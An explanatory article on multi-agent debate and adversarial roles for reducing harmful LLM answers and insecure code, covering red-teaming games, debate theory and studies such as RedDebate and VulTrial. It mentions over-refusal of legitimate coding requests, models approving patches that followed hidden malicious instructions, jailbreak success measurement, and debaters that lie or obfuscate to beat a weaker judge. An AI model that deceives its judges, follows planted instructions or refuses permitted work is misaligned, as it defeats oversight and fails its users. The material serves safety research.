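# Multi-agent debate and adversarial roles for safer language model outputs and more secure code

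## How language models are set to debate, criticise and attack one another

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually answers a request alone. In a multi-agent system, developers put several models, or several copies of one model, to work on the same request. Each one, called an agent, gets a role, instructions and sometimes tools or a memory. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read one another's answers and respond over one or more rounds. Some systems also give an agent an adversarial role, such as critic, prosecutor or attacker, by instructing or rewarding it to oppose another agent. Researchers first tried debate between chatbots on arithmetic, translation and factual questions. Since 2023 they have also applied it to two safety problems, harmful answers and insecure code.

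### The two problems

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training doesn't always work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in September, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Users can also write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The *Second key update*, in which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises findings from the International AI Safety Report, describes safeguards against misuse as improved but still fragile against sophisticated attacks.

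Insecure code is hard to notice because it usually works. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) into 450 programming tasks and gave them to six leading coding agents. The task descriptions never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether each program did its job and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The agents' code worked on 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but no agent produced code that was both working and secure on more than 25.1 per cent.

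One task was to rebuild a service that imports an archive of text files. The model Kimi-K3 wrote the service and 33 checks, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because the file parser it chose lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used a restricted version of the same parser and passed all the tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review that re-ran many techniques for improving generated code, found a similar gap on another benchmark, SusVibes, where every frontier model passed the functional tests on 38 to 44 percentage points more tasks than it passed the security tests.

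The six agents did not all secure the same tasks. The best single agent secured 113 of the 450, while 198 were secured by at least one agent and 252 by none. Wu and colleagues conclude that a second model reviewing the first would cover more than any agent alone. This is plausible, but 198 is the most that pooling these six attempts could yield, and reaching it would require a reviewer to recognise the secure version wherever one exists.

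### Why a model can miss its own mistake

The form of review that needs the least computation is self-critique, in which the same model rereads and revises its answer, with or without written rules. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this fails. A model was asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn to the three found by dividing one circumference by the other. The model answered three, reviewed its work, listed reasons why the work was sound, and answered three again. Liang and colleagues use the term "degeneration of thought" for a model's failure to produce new ideas through further reflection once it has settled on an answer. On 200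 trick questions of this sort, self-reflection raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo only from 26.0 to 27.5 per cent.

The failure has two possible explanations. The model may not know better, or it may know better and not apply what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated them by planting the same error in two places, once in the user's message and once in the model's own reply. Told by a user that 1 + 1 is 3, a model corrected the sum. With the same statement planted in its own reply, it stopped there and corrected nothing. Tsui measures the difference as

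blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80 per cent of users' errors but only 28 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 65 per cent, the relative drop between the two rates. The average over 14 open models was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so models can regain some of the lost ability without a second agent.

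Tests that use planted errors overstate how much it helps to present a model's errors as someone else's, though. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made themselves, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The rest may well reflect things the models did not know, and a second look by the same model is unlikely to help much with those.

Self-review is also biased when the task is to approve an action. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code patches and computer actions for correctness or risk, some in a fresh conversation and others in the conversation that had produced them. In a fresh conversation, a patch that passed a project's tests got a higher rating than a failing patch 99 per cent of the time. That fell to 89 per cent when a model rated its patch in the same reply in which it wrote it. In one setting the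 bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6-Sol completed securely rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent. Two other models improved by more than 15 percentage points, and a fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by about one. A second agent acting as a security critic also serves as a reminder to write secure code, so a fair comparison has to give a model working alone that reminder too.

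### A basic debate, step by step

Most later systems adapt a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They illustrate it with a school problem in which a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems.

1. **Separate answers.** Two copies of one model answer without seeing each other's work. Agent 1 sets up the algebra wrongly, tries some values and arrives at 225. Agent 2 finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, 595 gems in all.
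2. **Exchange.** A program pastes each agent's whole reply, reasoning included, into the other's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. **Revision.** Agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies but still miscounts the emeralds, and moves to 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. After another exchange, Agent 1 also answers 595.
4. **Verdict.** There is no separate judge here. The answer on which the agents agree is the result.

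The agents were not guaranteed to agree, but they nearly always did. Du and colleagues found them rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. An agent that gives way easily can also accept a wrong answer.

With three agents and two rounds, debate scored 81.8 per cent on arithmetic, compared with 67.0 for one agent, 72.1 for one agent reflecting on its answer and 69.0 for a simple majority vote among agents. The gap between debate and the vote is good evidence that the exchange between agents improved accuracy. On school word problems, debate scored 85.0 and the vote 81.0, each with a margin of error of nearly four points, so it is unclear whether the exchange helped there.

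### Who sees what, and who decides

Later systems keep most of these steps and change the roles. The important differences are what each agent can read and which agent makes the final decision.

**Equal peers** have the same instructions and read everything the others wrote in earlier rounds. In Du and colleagues' version, they also decide together. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) applies debate to harmful requests and instead leaves the verdict to an evaluator outside the debate, which labels every answer afterwards. The paper's reason is that agents that share a mistaken belief may all answer unsafely, and then none of them can correct the others.

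**A supporter and an opponent** argue opposite sides. In Liang and colleagues' system, two debaters speak in a fixed order and read the whole debate so far, and the opponent is instructed to disagree. A judge reads the same record and decides after each round whether the debate has produced a solution. If the rounds run out, it extracts an answer from the record. The system scored 37.0 per cent on the trick questions, ten points above self-reflection, though it needed a moderate level of opposition to do well. The judge also tended to favour a debater that ran on the same underlying model as the judge. Asad and colleagues use a variant in which a "devil" agent rejects whatever a debater says and an "angel" agent endorses it. Both agents do this whether or not the answer is safe, so they push the debater to reconsider but leave it to decide what to change.

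**A questioner** asks other agents about their answers without offering its own. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) describes a 2023 system by Cohen and colleagues in which one copy of ChatGPT cross-examines another, on the theory that a model inventing facts will contradict itself under follow-up questions. RedDebate has a "Socratic" agent that reads each round's answers and asks for evidence, examples or clarification. The questioned agents then decide whether to revise their answers.

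In a **critic and author** arrangement, the author produces an output and the critic looks for faults in it, often reading the author's reasoning as well. The author then revises the output if the aim is a better answer. When the aim is a verdict, the critic may give it, as in GPTLens, a 2023 system for finding flaws in code. An auditor lists possible vulnerabilities, and a critic instructed to be harsh decides which to accept.

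**A mock court with a prosecutor, a defender and a jury** leaves the verdict to the jury rather than the critic. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such court, VulTrial, which decides whether a piece of code is vulnerable. The prosecutor first sees only the code and lists alleged flaws. The defender sees the code and the allegations, and rebuts each one or concedes it and proposes a repair. A moderator summarises both sides. The jury, a single agent, reads the code, both arguments and the summary, and rules on each allegation.

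**An attacker** writes inputs meant to make **a defender** behave unsafely, a practice called red-teaming, and can use the defender's replies to choose its next attempt. Unlike debaters, the two do not argue about a shared question, and the defender sees only a message that might have come from any user. A safety classifier, a model that labels answers safe or unsafe, usually decides who won. For code, a program can judge the result. The security tests of Wu and colleagues run an attack against the finished software and record whether it works, so no agent has to be persuaded.

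**An independent re-checker** rates the finished answer or code without seeing the conversation that produced it, and the work is accepted or rejected based on that rating. This is the fresh-conversation condition in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. The re-checker can be a copy of the model that produced the work. This removes the bias they measured, but not the gaps in knowledge that the two copies share.

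### Improving, judging and training

Papers use the word "debate" for procedures with three different purposes. The first is to improve an answer. The agents discuss it and the user gets the revised version, but the models themselves don't change, so the next request requires another debate. The gem problem is an example.

Models can also use debate to judge an existing answer. VulTrial judges the code it is given but does not repair it. ChatEval, a 2023 system that Chern and colleagues describe, uses a team of agents to evaluate other models' writing. A system that is very good at spotting bad answers may still be unable to produce good ones.

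The remaining use is training. Du and colleagues remarked that the improved answers from debates could serve as training data. In one version of RedDebate, Asad and colleagues turn unsafe episodes into written lessons and fine-tune the debaters on them, adjusting the models' internal parameters with a little further training. The test is then how the models behave in later conversations. A gain in one of these uses is weak evidence of a gain in the others, and the studies also measure them differently.

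### The basic measures

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A team sends an assistant 100 harmful requests, three times each, and a judge labels 30 of the 300 answers unsafe. The unsafe answers come from 20 different requests. The team also sends 50 harmless requests, and the assistant declines four. A reviewing system then checks 100 functions, 20 of which contain a vulnerability. It raises 24 alarms, 16 of them correct.

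| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of answers that the judge labels unsafe | 30 of 300, or 10% |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model declines | 4 of 50, or 8% |
| Recall | Share of real flaws that the reviewer finds | 16 of 20, or 80% |
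| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | 16 of 24, or 67% |
| False positive rate | Share of sound functions that the reviewer wrongly flags | 8 of 80, or 10% |

The same 300 answers give an error rate of 10 per cent and an attack success rate of 20 per cent. The attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1 per cent chance per attempt becomes about 60 per cent over 90 attempts. The choice of judge matters at least as much as the number of attempts. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when the judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, though many of those replies were not answers at all. The rate was 2.7 per cent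 when a model graded whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer to the request.

In their debate study, Asad and colleagues include every answer from every round in the error rate, so a bad first draft counts against a system even if the agent later corrects it. The error rate is therefore not the share of users who would receive an unsafe final answer.

A model that declines every request has an error rate of zero, so over-refusal should be reported alongside the error rate. Anthropic found that its model Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Similarly, a program that does nothing passes every security test, so Wu and colleagues report the share of tasks for which the code passes both functional and security tests.

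Code reviewers must trade recall against false alarms. Widyasari and colleagues count a function as vulnerable only if the jury finds at least one allegation valid, rates it highly severe and recommends an immediate fix. A looser rule would catch more flaws but also flag more sound code. The rarer flaws are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If the reviewer in the example read 1,000 functions containing the same 20 flaws, with the same recall and false positive rate, it would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and its precision would fall from 67 to 14 per cent.

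### A short history

Irving and colleagues introduced debate to AI safety in 2018, proposing that AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge could supervise systems more capable than the judge. In May 2023 two groups tried debate between chatbots. Du and colleagues aimed to improve reasoning and factual accuracy, and three debating agents raised accuracy on short biographies of computer scientists from 66.0 to 73.8 per cent. Liang and colleagues wanted to stop models from sticking to their first answer. Neither group tested harmful requests or code security. Later that year, GPTLens applied auditor and critic roles to code. In January 2024 Chern and colleagues adapted Du and colleagues' procedure to prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies, and warned that one toxic agent might corrupt the others. RedDebate and VulTrial followed in 2025.

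## What theory predicts about debate and attacker-defender games

The 2018 proposal that introduced debate to AI safety included a theorem about when honesty is a winning strategy. Researchers have since proved related results about attackers and defenders, and about groups of agents that exchange answers and vote. Debate before a judge and attacker-defender games favour honest or safe behaviour if every player plays as well as possible. Discussion among peers does not favour the truth, at least in a simple model where agents only count one another's answers.

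### Two debaters and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same.

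In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or hear every other argument about beaches and weather. If each debater picks its strongest point, one short exchange can stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments.

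To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If an agent can hand H a piece of evidence to check, the range grows to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Now add an opponent. For a question q, Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every reply y:

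there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting the primes below a very large number shows how a weak judge can manage this. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. For numbers of n bits there are about 2^n candidates, but the judge does only some additions and one test.

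The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies H without error. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely instead on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They give several reasons why it might fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Real agents will also play only nearly optimally, and nobody had shown that such play is nearly honest.

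The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the agents took turns to reveal. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. In the debate, the honest agent won on 88.9 per cent of the images, or 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start. The agents had full access to the judge and searched 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, so the result is some evidence about near-optimal play, but not about language models arguing in words.

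### Making honesty affordable

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters because a liar will win in practice if the honest debater must do vastly more work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out all T steps of a computation, debater B says one step is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The protocol allows cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't confer with each other.

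Human judgements vary, so another version asks A to predict them. Suppose A is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and estimates that three quarters of human raters would call one study flawed. If B disputes this, the judge polls raters, and A wins if the share is close enough to three quarters. This version works only if the final result is not too sensitive to any one judgement. If shifting every judgement's probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final result by at most Kδ, the number of human judgements needed grows as K². The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate makes it win more often.

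The drawback is that A must write out an argument so complete that a human could, in principle, check all of it. For a large change to a program, A would have to explain how and why every piece of code works. It would be far less work for A to state a few sub-claims and defend only the one that B attacks, as in the prime-counting game. But this allows obfuscated arguments, in which A splits a false claim so that nobody can find the false part.

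Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that the claim is false. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but to find it B would have to factor the number, which is the hard problem that RSA encryption relies on. B therefore loses the debate despite knowing that A is wrong.

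Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving B an easier job. Their protocol works as follows.

1. **Claim.** A, the prover, answers the question, and B, the estimator, gives a probability for the answer. A earns a starting reward if its answer matches one that the protocol draws at random from B's estimate.
2. **Split.** A breaks the claim into sub-claims, and B gives probabilities for them.
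3. **Challenge.** The protocol compares B's earlier estimate for the claim with what its new probabilities imply. A gains points by predicting whether the earlier estimate was too high or too low, and loses points if the prediction is wrong.
4. **Descent.** A chooses one sub-claim, and the two repeat the process on it. At the lowest level, human judgement replaces B's estimates.

B no longer has to locate the flaw. If A divides the possible factors into q ranges, B can assign a probability of 1/q that each claim of "no factor in this range" is false. Unless A knows where the factor is, it can't find an estimate that is far off, so it gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

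The guarantee depends on the argument's stability. In a ρ-stable argument, if each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof in which all 100 steps must hold has a ρ of 100.

Let d be the number of levels. On nearly all questions, an honest A that knows the answers to its sub-claims and has a ρ-stable argument earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does. For any A, honest or not, some B can hold A's average reward to

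(probability that A answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η.

The error term η can be as small as B's available computation allows, so an A that is right only 80 per cent of the time can receive little more than 0.8/ρ^(d+1) and does better by being right more often. B's computation, counted in calls to A's strategy, grows as q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question, so each claim must have few sub-claims. The rewards are also small. With ρ at 4 and three levels, the honest reward is 1/256, so detecting it in training would take many debates.

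The protocol needs stability only to accept true arguments. B can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, but the protocol also rejects a true argument if A has no stable way to make it. The original main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to code review. A reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Under their protocol, a programmer gains little by submitting code with undiscoverable bugs, because the reviewer can assign low probabilities without identifying the bug. They leave experiments with language models to future work.

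Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, the right incentives and at least one truthful side. They prove that a single untrusted model can convince a weak checker without an opponent if the result is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human judgements doesn't change it. The checker can then test a sample of the judgements, but it has to verify all of them when a single one can flip the result. This robustness condition resembles stability, so arguments still need to tolerate small errors even without an opponent.

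### An attacker and a defender at equilibrium

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also models red-teaming as a zero-sum game, in which an attacker writes a prompt and a defender replies. Its training method, Self-RedTeam, uses one language model for both roles. In the theory, a reward model gives each reply a score between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a bare refusal scores zero, and other safe replies score zero or more. The defender tries to maximize the average score, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

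A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player chooses each move a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove by contradiction that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt has r ≥ 0, which makes it safe by the reward model's standard.

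1. Suppose that some prompt draws an unsafe reply, with a score of −1.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and force the average down to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't improve its result, so the average must already be −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything and score at least zero. It would gain by switching, so the pair was not at equilibrium after all.

The conclusion covers prompts that the attacker never sends, which no finite test could do. However, the proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, and language models usually sample their replies. If a helpful, safe reply scores 0.5 and an unsafe one scores −1, a defender that replies unsafely one time in ten still averages 0.35. The argument shows only that the average isn't negative for prompts the equilibrium attacker doesn't send, so the defender could still occasionally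 reply to them unsafely.

The game that Liu and colleagues train on differs from this one because it adds other rewards, which they interpret as constraints on the players. One constraint is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They argue that the theorem still applies unchanged, but the third step of the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which the constraint forbids. The argument still works if some permitted defender is always safe, for example one that refuses only harmful requests. Whether a given model can learn to do that has to be tested.

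The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will find one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Each training step makes a player slightly better against its current opponent, so the players can cycle without settling, as they would in rock-paper-scissors if each always switched to the move that beats the other's last one. Irving and colleagues feared a similar cycle in debate, in which agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. An attacker also tries only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and training doesn't reward the defender for fixing an unsafe reply that no attack has found. In practice, Self-RedTeam made many attacks less successful but didn't stop them all.

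### When agents only exchange answers and vote

Many debates between language models have no winner and end in a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a mathematical model to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the vote.

In the model, each agent holds some points for every possible answer. It gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of its points. After each round, it adds one point to an answer for every agent it observes giving that answer, itself included. Let p be an agent's belief in the correct answer, which is also its chance of giving it. If the agents it observes have the same average belief as it does, then

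expected p after the next round = p now.

A process with this property is called a martingale. An example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which can rise or fall on any one bet but has no tendency in either direction. The property holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when agents read only some of the others.

A small example shows what this means for a vote. Three agents face a question with two possible answers, and each starts with three points for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Each is therefore right 60 per cent of the time. If they vote without any discussion, the majority is right with probability

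0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

Now suppose that they read all three answers, update their points and answer again. Each agent then has eight points.

| Right answers in the first round | Chance of this | Each agent's chance of being right next | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8, or 75.0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8, or 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8, or 50.0% | 50.0% |
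| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8, or 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 60.0% | 64.2% |

The discussion leaves the agents' average accuracy at exactly 60 per cent. The vote's accuracy falls slightly, from 64.8 to 64.2 per cent, because the agents have all read the same answers and are now more likely to be wrong together.

Majority voting works better with more agents when the agents are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each of N such agents is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). With p at 0.6 and 101 agents, that is at least 86.7 per cent. But voting magnifies error when agents are wrong more often than right. If three independent agents are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

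Choi and colleagues tested debate and voting with five agents on seven benchmarks. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, the best form of debate 73.8 and a vote without discussion 76.9. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. Debate beat voting on some individual benchmarks, including medical questions with Qwen.

These results cast doubt on the advantage over voting that Du and colleagues found in 2023. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier paper's method to extract answers from the agents' replies, debate beat voting on school word problems by 75.3 to 67.0 per cent. When they had every agent put its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0 to 88.7 per cent. Some of debate's apparent benefit may therefore have come from replies that were easier for a program to read.

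The agents' average accuracy mostly stayed level from round to round, as the model predicts, but discussion can also lower it. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic, for example, fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent over five rounds.

An important limitation of the model is that its agents count answers and ignore reasons. In the gem problem from Du and colleagues' paper, however, one agent corrected its own work after reading a correct derivation. If good derivations persuade more often than bad ones, beliefs will drift towards the truth and the martingale result won't hold. The theorem is best read as showing that debate needs some such advantage for correct answers.

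When Choi and colleagues prevented any agent that had reached the right answer from changing it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent. This required knowing the right answers in advance. For code, security tests like those of Wu and colleagues could partly substitute for that knowledge, but judgements about harmful text can rarely be checked as reliably.

### How real systems differ from the theory

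Most debate systems prompt their agents to argue and don't train them to win. The theorems of Irving, Brown-Cohen and their colleagues apply to players that search for the best available move, but an agent told to criticise may produce an objection that is only plausible. Du and colleagues' debaters tended to agree with one another even when they should not have. Fixed roles create a different problem, because the prosecutor in VulTrial has to allege flaws even in sound code, whereas a debater in the 2018 game could take the honest side. The theorems are a reason to try training debaters, but only weak evidence that prompting them will work.

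The theorems also assume that the judge's standard is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left open whether their results hold when the judge answers some questions wrongly. A language model judge may have the same blind spots as the debaters, particularly if they are all copies of one model. Better training could make this worse, since a debater trained to win is rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Self-RedTeam also depends on accurate judgments. If its reward model wrongly labels an attack safe, the attacker gets no reward and the defender learns nothing from the attack.

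Using copies of one model gives both debaters equal ability, which the 2018 proposal calls for. But the copies also share gaps in knowledge, so both may miss the same vulnerability. Shared errors weaken voting too. Suppose the three agents in the earlier example give identical answers on half the questions and independent answers on the rest, while each remains right 60 per cent of the time. Their vote is then right 62.4 per cent of the time, so half the gain from voting disappears. If they always give identical answers, there is no gain.

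*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters may still disclose unwanted information in the transcript while following the rules of the task. For example, two agents debating whether an answer is dangerous might repeat its dangerous details, even if the judge reaches the right verdict. Hiding the transcript from the user would reduce that risk, but anyone who reads the debate to check the verdict would still see the details.

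## Experiments in which models debate and revise unsafe answers

In January 2024, Chern and colleagues published an early test of debate on hostile prompts. They paired safer models with less safe ones, using Du and colleagues' procedure, and measured how each changed the other. The safer models improved the less safe ones but often got worse themselves.

### Pairing safer and less safe models

The prompts were 100 opening messages from Anthropic's collection of 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers to provoke its models. The agents came from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 families. Some had safety training, and one was a Llama chat model that a developer had retrained on uncensored conversations. Chern and colleagues also instructed each agent to be harmless, neutral or harmful. In each debate, two agents answered the prompt, read each other's answers and revised their own twice.

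Perspective, a public tool, and a Llama 2 model each scored every reply for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers had fine-tuned the Llama 2 model to estimate the probability that a message is offensive. Its scores are the better guide because on labelled test messages it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.746, against 0.475 for Perspective.

| Agent | Partner | Score before | Score after two rounds |
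|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored Llama, harmful | None (rereads its own answer) | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Uncensored Llama, harmful | Llama chat model, harmless | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Uncensored Llama, harmful | Another harmful copy | 0.619 | 0.519 |
| Llama chat model, harmless | Uncensored Llama, harmful | 0.279 | 0.358 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, neutral | GPT-3 Davinci, harmful | 0.198 | 0.671 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, harmful | GPT-3 Davinci, neutral | 0.672 | 0.826 |

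A harmless partner helped the harmful Llama agent more than rereading its own answer did. A harmful partner helped only about as much as rereading, so the benefit seems to come from what the partner wrote rather than from having a partner. The harmless agent got worse, though by less than the harmful one improved. If the chat model was available, using it alone would have been better, because it scored 0.273 without a debate.

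In the Davinci pair, neither agent was instructed to be harmless, and both ended up more toxic than they started. Chern and colleagues conclude that the good influence is generally stronger than the bad, but that this depends on the models and their instructions.

The numbers are also noisy. Davinci with harmless instructions scored 0.405 before any revision in the single-agent test, but 0.213 and 0.220 at the same stage in the paired test, so differences of about 0.2 can evidently arise without any debate. Another problem is that toxicity scores measure offensive language, so polite instructions for a crime may score well. In one example that the paper presents as a success, an agent first listed crimes and ways to commit them. After reading another agent's refusal, it still agreed to help, but warned the user about going to jail.

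### How RedDebate works

RedDebate, which Asad and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests newer models on more prompts and scores them with LlamaGuard, a classifier made to detect unsafe content. The main experiments use two groups of small open models: the Mistral trio (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini) and the Gemma trio (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and R1-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1).

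The prompts come from two benchmarks. HarmBench supplies 400 direct requests for harmful material. CoSafe supplies indirect requests that come up during a conversation, and models give far fewer unsafe answers to these. The full procedure has five steps.

1. **Answers.** Three debaters answer the same request without seeing one another's replies.
2. **Discussion.** Each debater reads all three answers and writes a new one. They do this twice, which makes three rounds and nine answers.
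3. **Evaluation.** LlamaGuard labels each of the nine answers safe or unsafe.
4. **Lesson.** If any answer is unsafe, the model GPT-4o-mini reads the whole debate with its labels and writes short instructions for avoiding the fault.
5. **Storage.** The instructions go into a long-term memory that the debaters use on later requests.

Asad and colleagues first ran the debates without the last two steps, to test the effect of discussion alone. They compared three versions. In the plain version, three peers debate. In the devil-angel version, one model debates and the other two play the devil and the angel, taking each role in turn. In the Socratic version, GPT-4o-mini asks the three debaters a question after each round except the last. Only the debaters' answers are scored.

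For one agent that answers P requests over T rounds, the two main measures are

error rate = unsafe answers ÷ (P × T)

agreement rate = changes from unsafe to safe between one round and the next ÷ (P × (T − 1)).

On HarmBench, each agent gives 1,200 answers and has 800 chances to change one. The "agreement rate" counts changes from unsafe to safe answers and ignores changes in the other direction, so it doesn't measure whether agents agree. An agent that is usually safe can't score highly, because it has few answers to correct. Mistral, the least safe model in its trio when answering alone, had the highest agreement rate in Socratic debate, at 26.3 per cent.

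### What discussion changes

The table gives error rates measured without any stored lessons. In self-revision, a model rereads and revises its own answer over the same number of rounds.

| Method | HarmBench, Mistral trio | HarmBench, Gemma trio | CoSafe, Mistral trio | CoSafe, Gemma trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
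| Peers | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Devil-angel | 24.9% | 36.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Socratic | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |

All three kinds of debate beat self-revision in both trios, but peer debate did so by only a small margin. In the Gemma trio, peer debate lowered the HarmBench error rate by 9.7 points from the single-answer rate, while self-revision lowered it by 7.4, so most of the improvement was possible without models reading each other's answers. For Llama, self-revision had a lower error rate than peer debate, at 19.1 per cent against 21.3. The case for a second agent is weaker still on reasoning tasks. *The Cost of Consensus* found that isolated self-correction matched or beat unguided debate on hard general-knowledge questions.

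The devil-angel version did well with the Mistral trio but did worse than plain peers with the Gemma trio. With a devil and an angel, 43.9 per cent of R1-8B's answers were unsafe, only slightly below the 44.8 per cent with a single answer. One reason may be that neither the devil nor the angel gives the debater feedback on whether the particular answer is unsafe.

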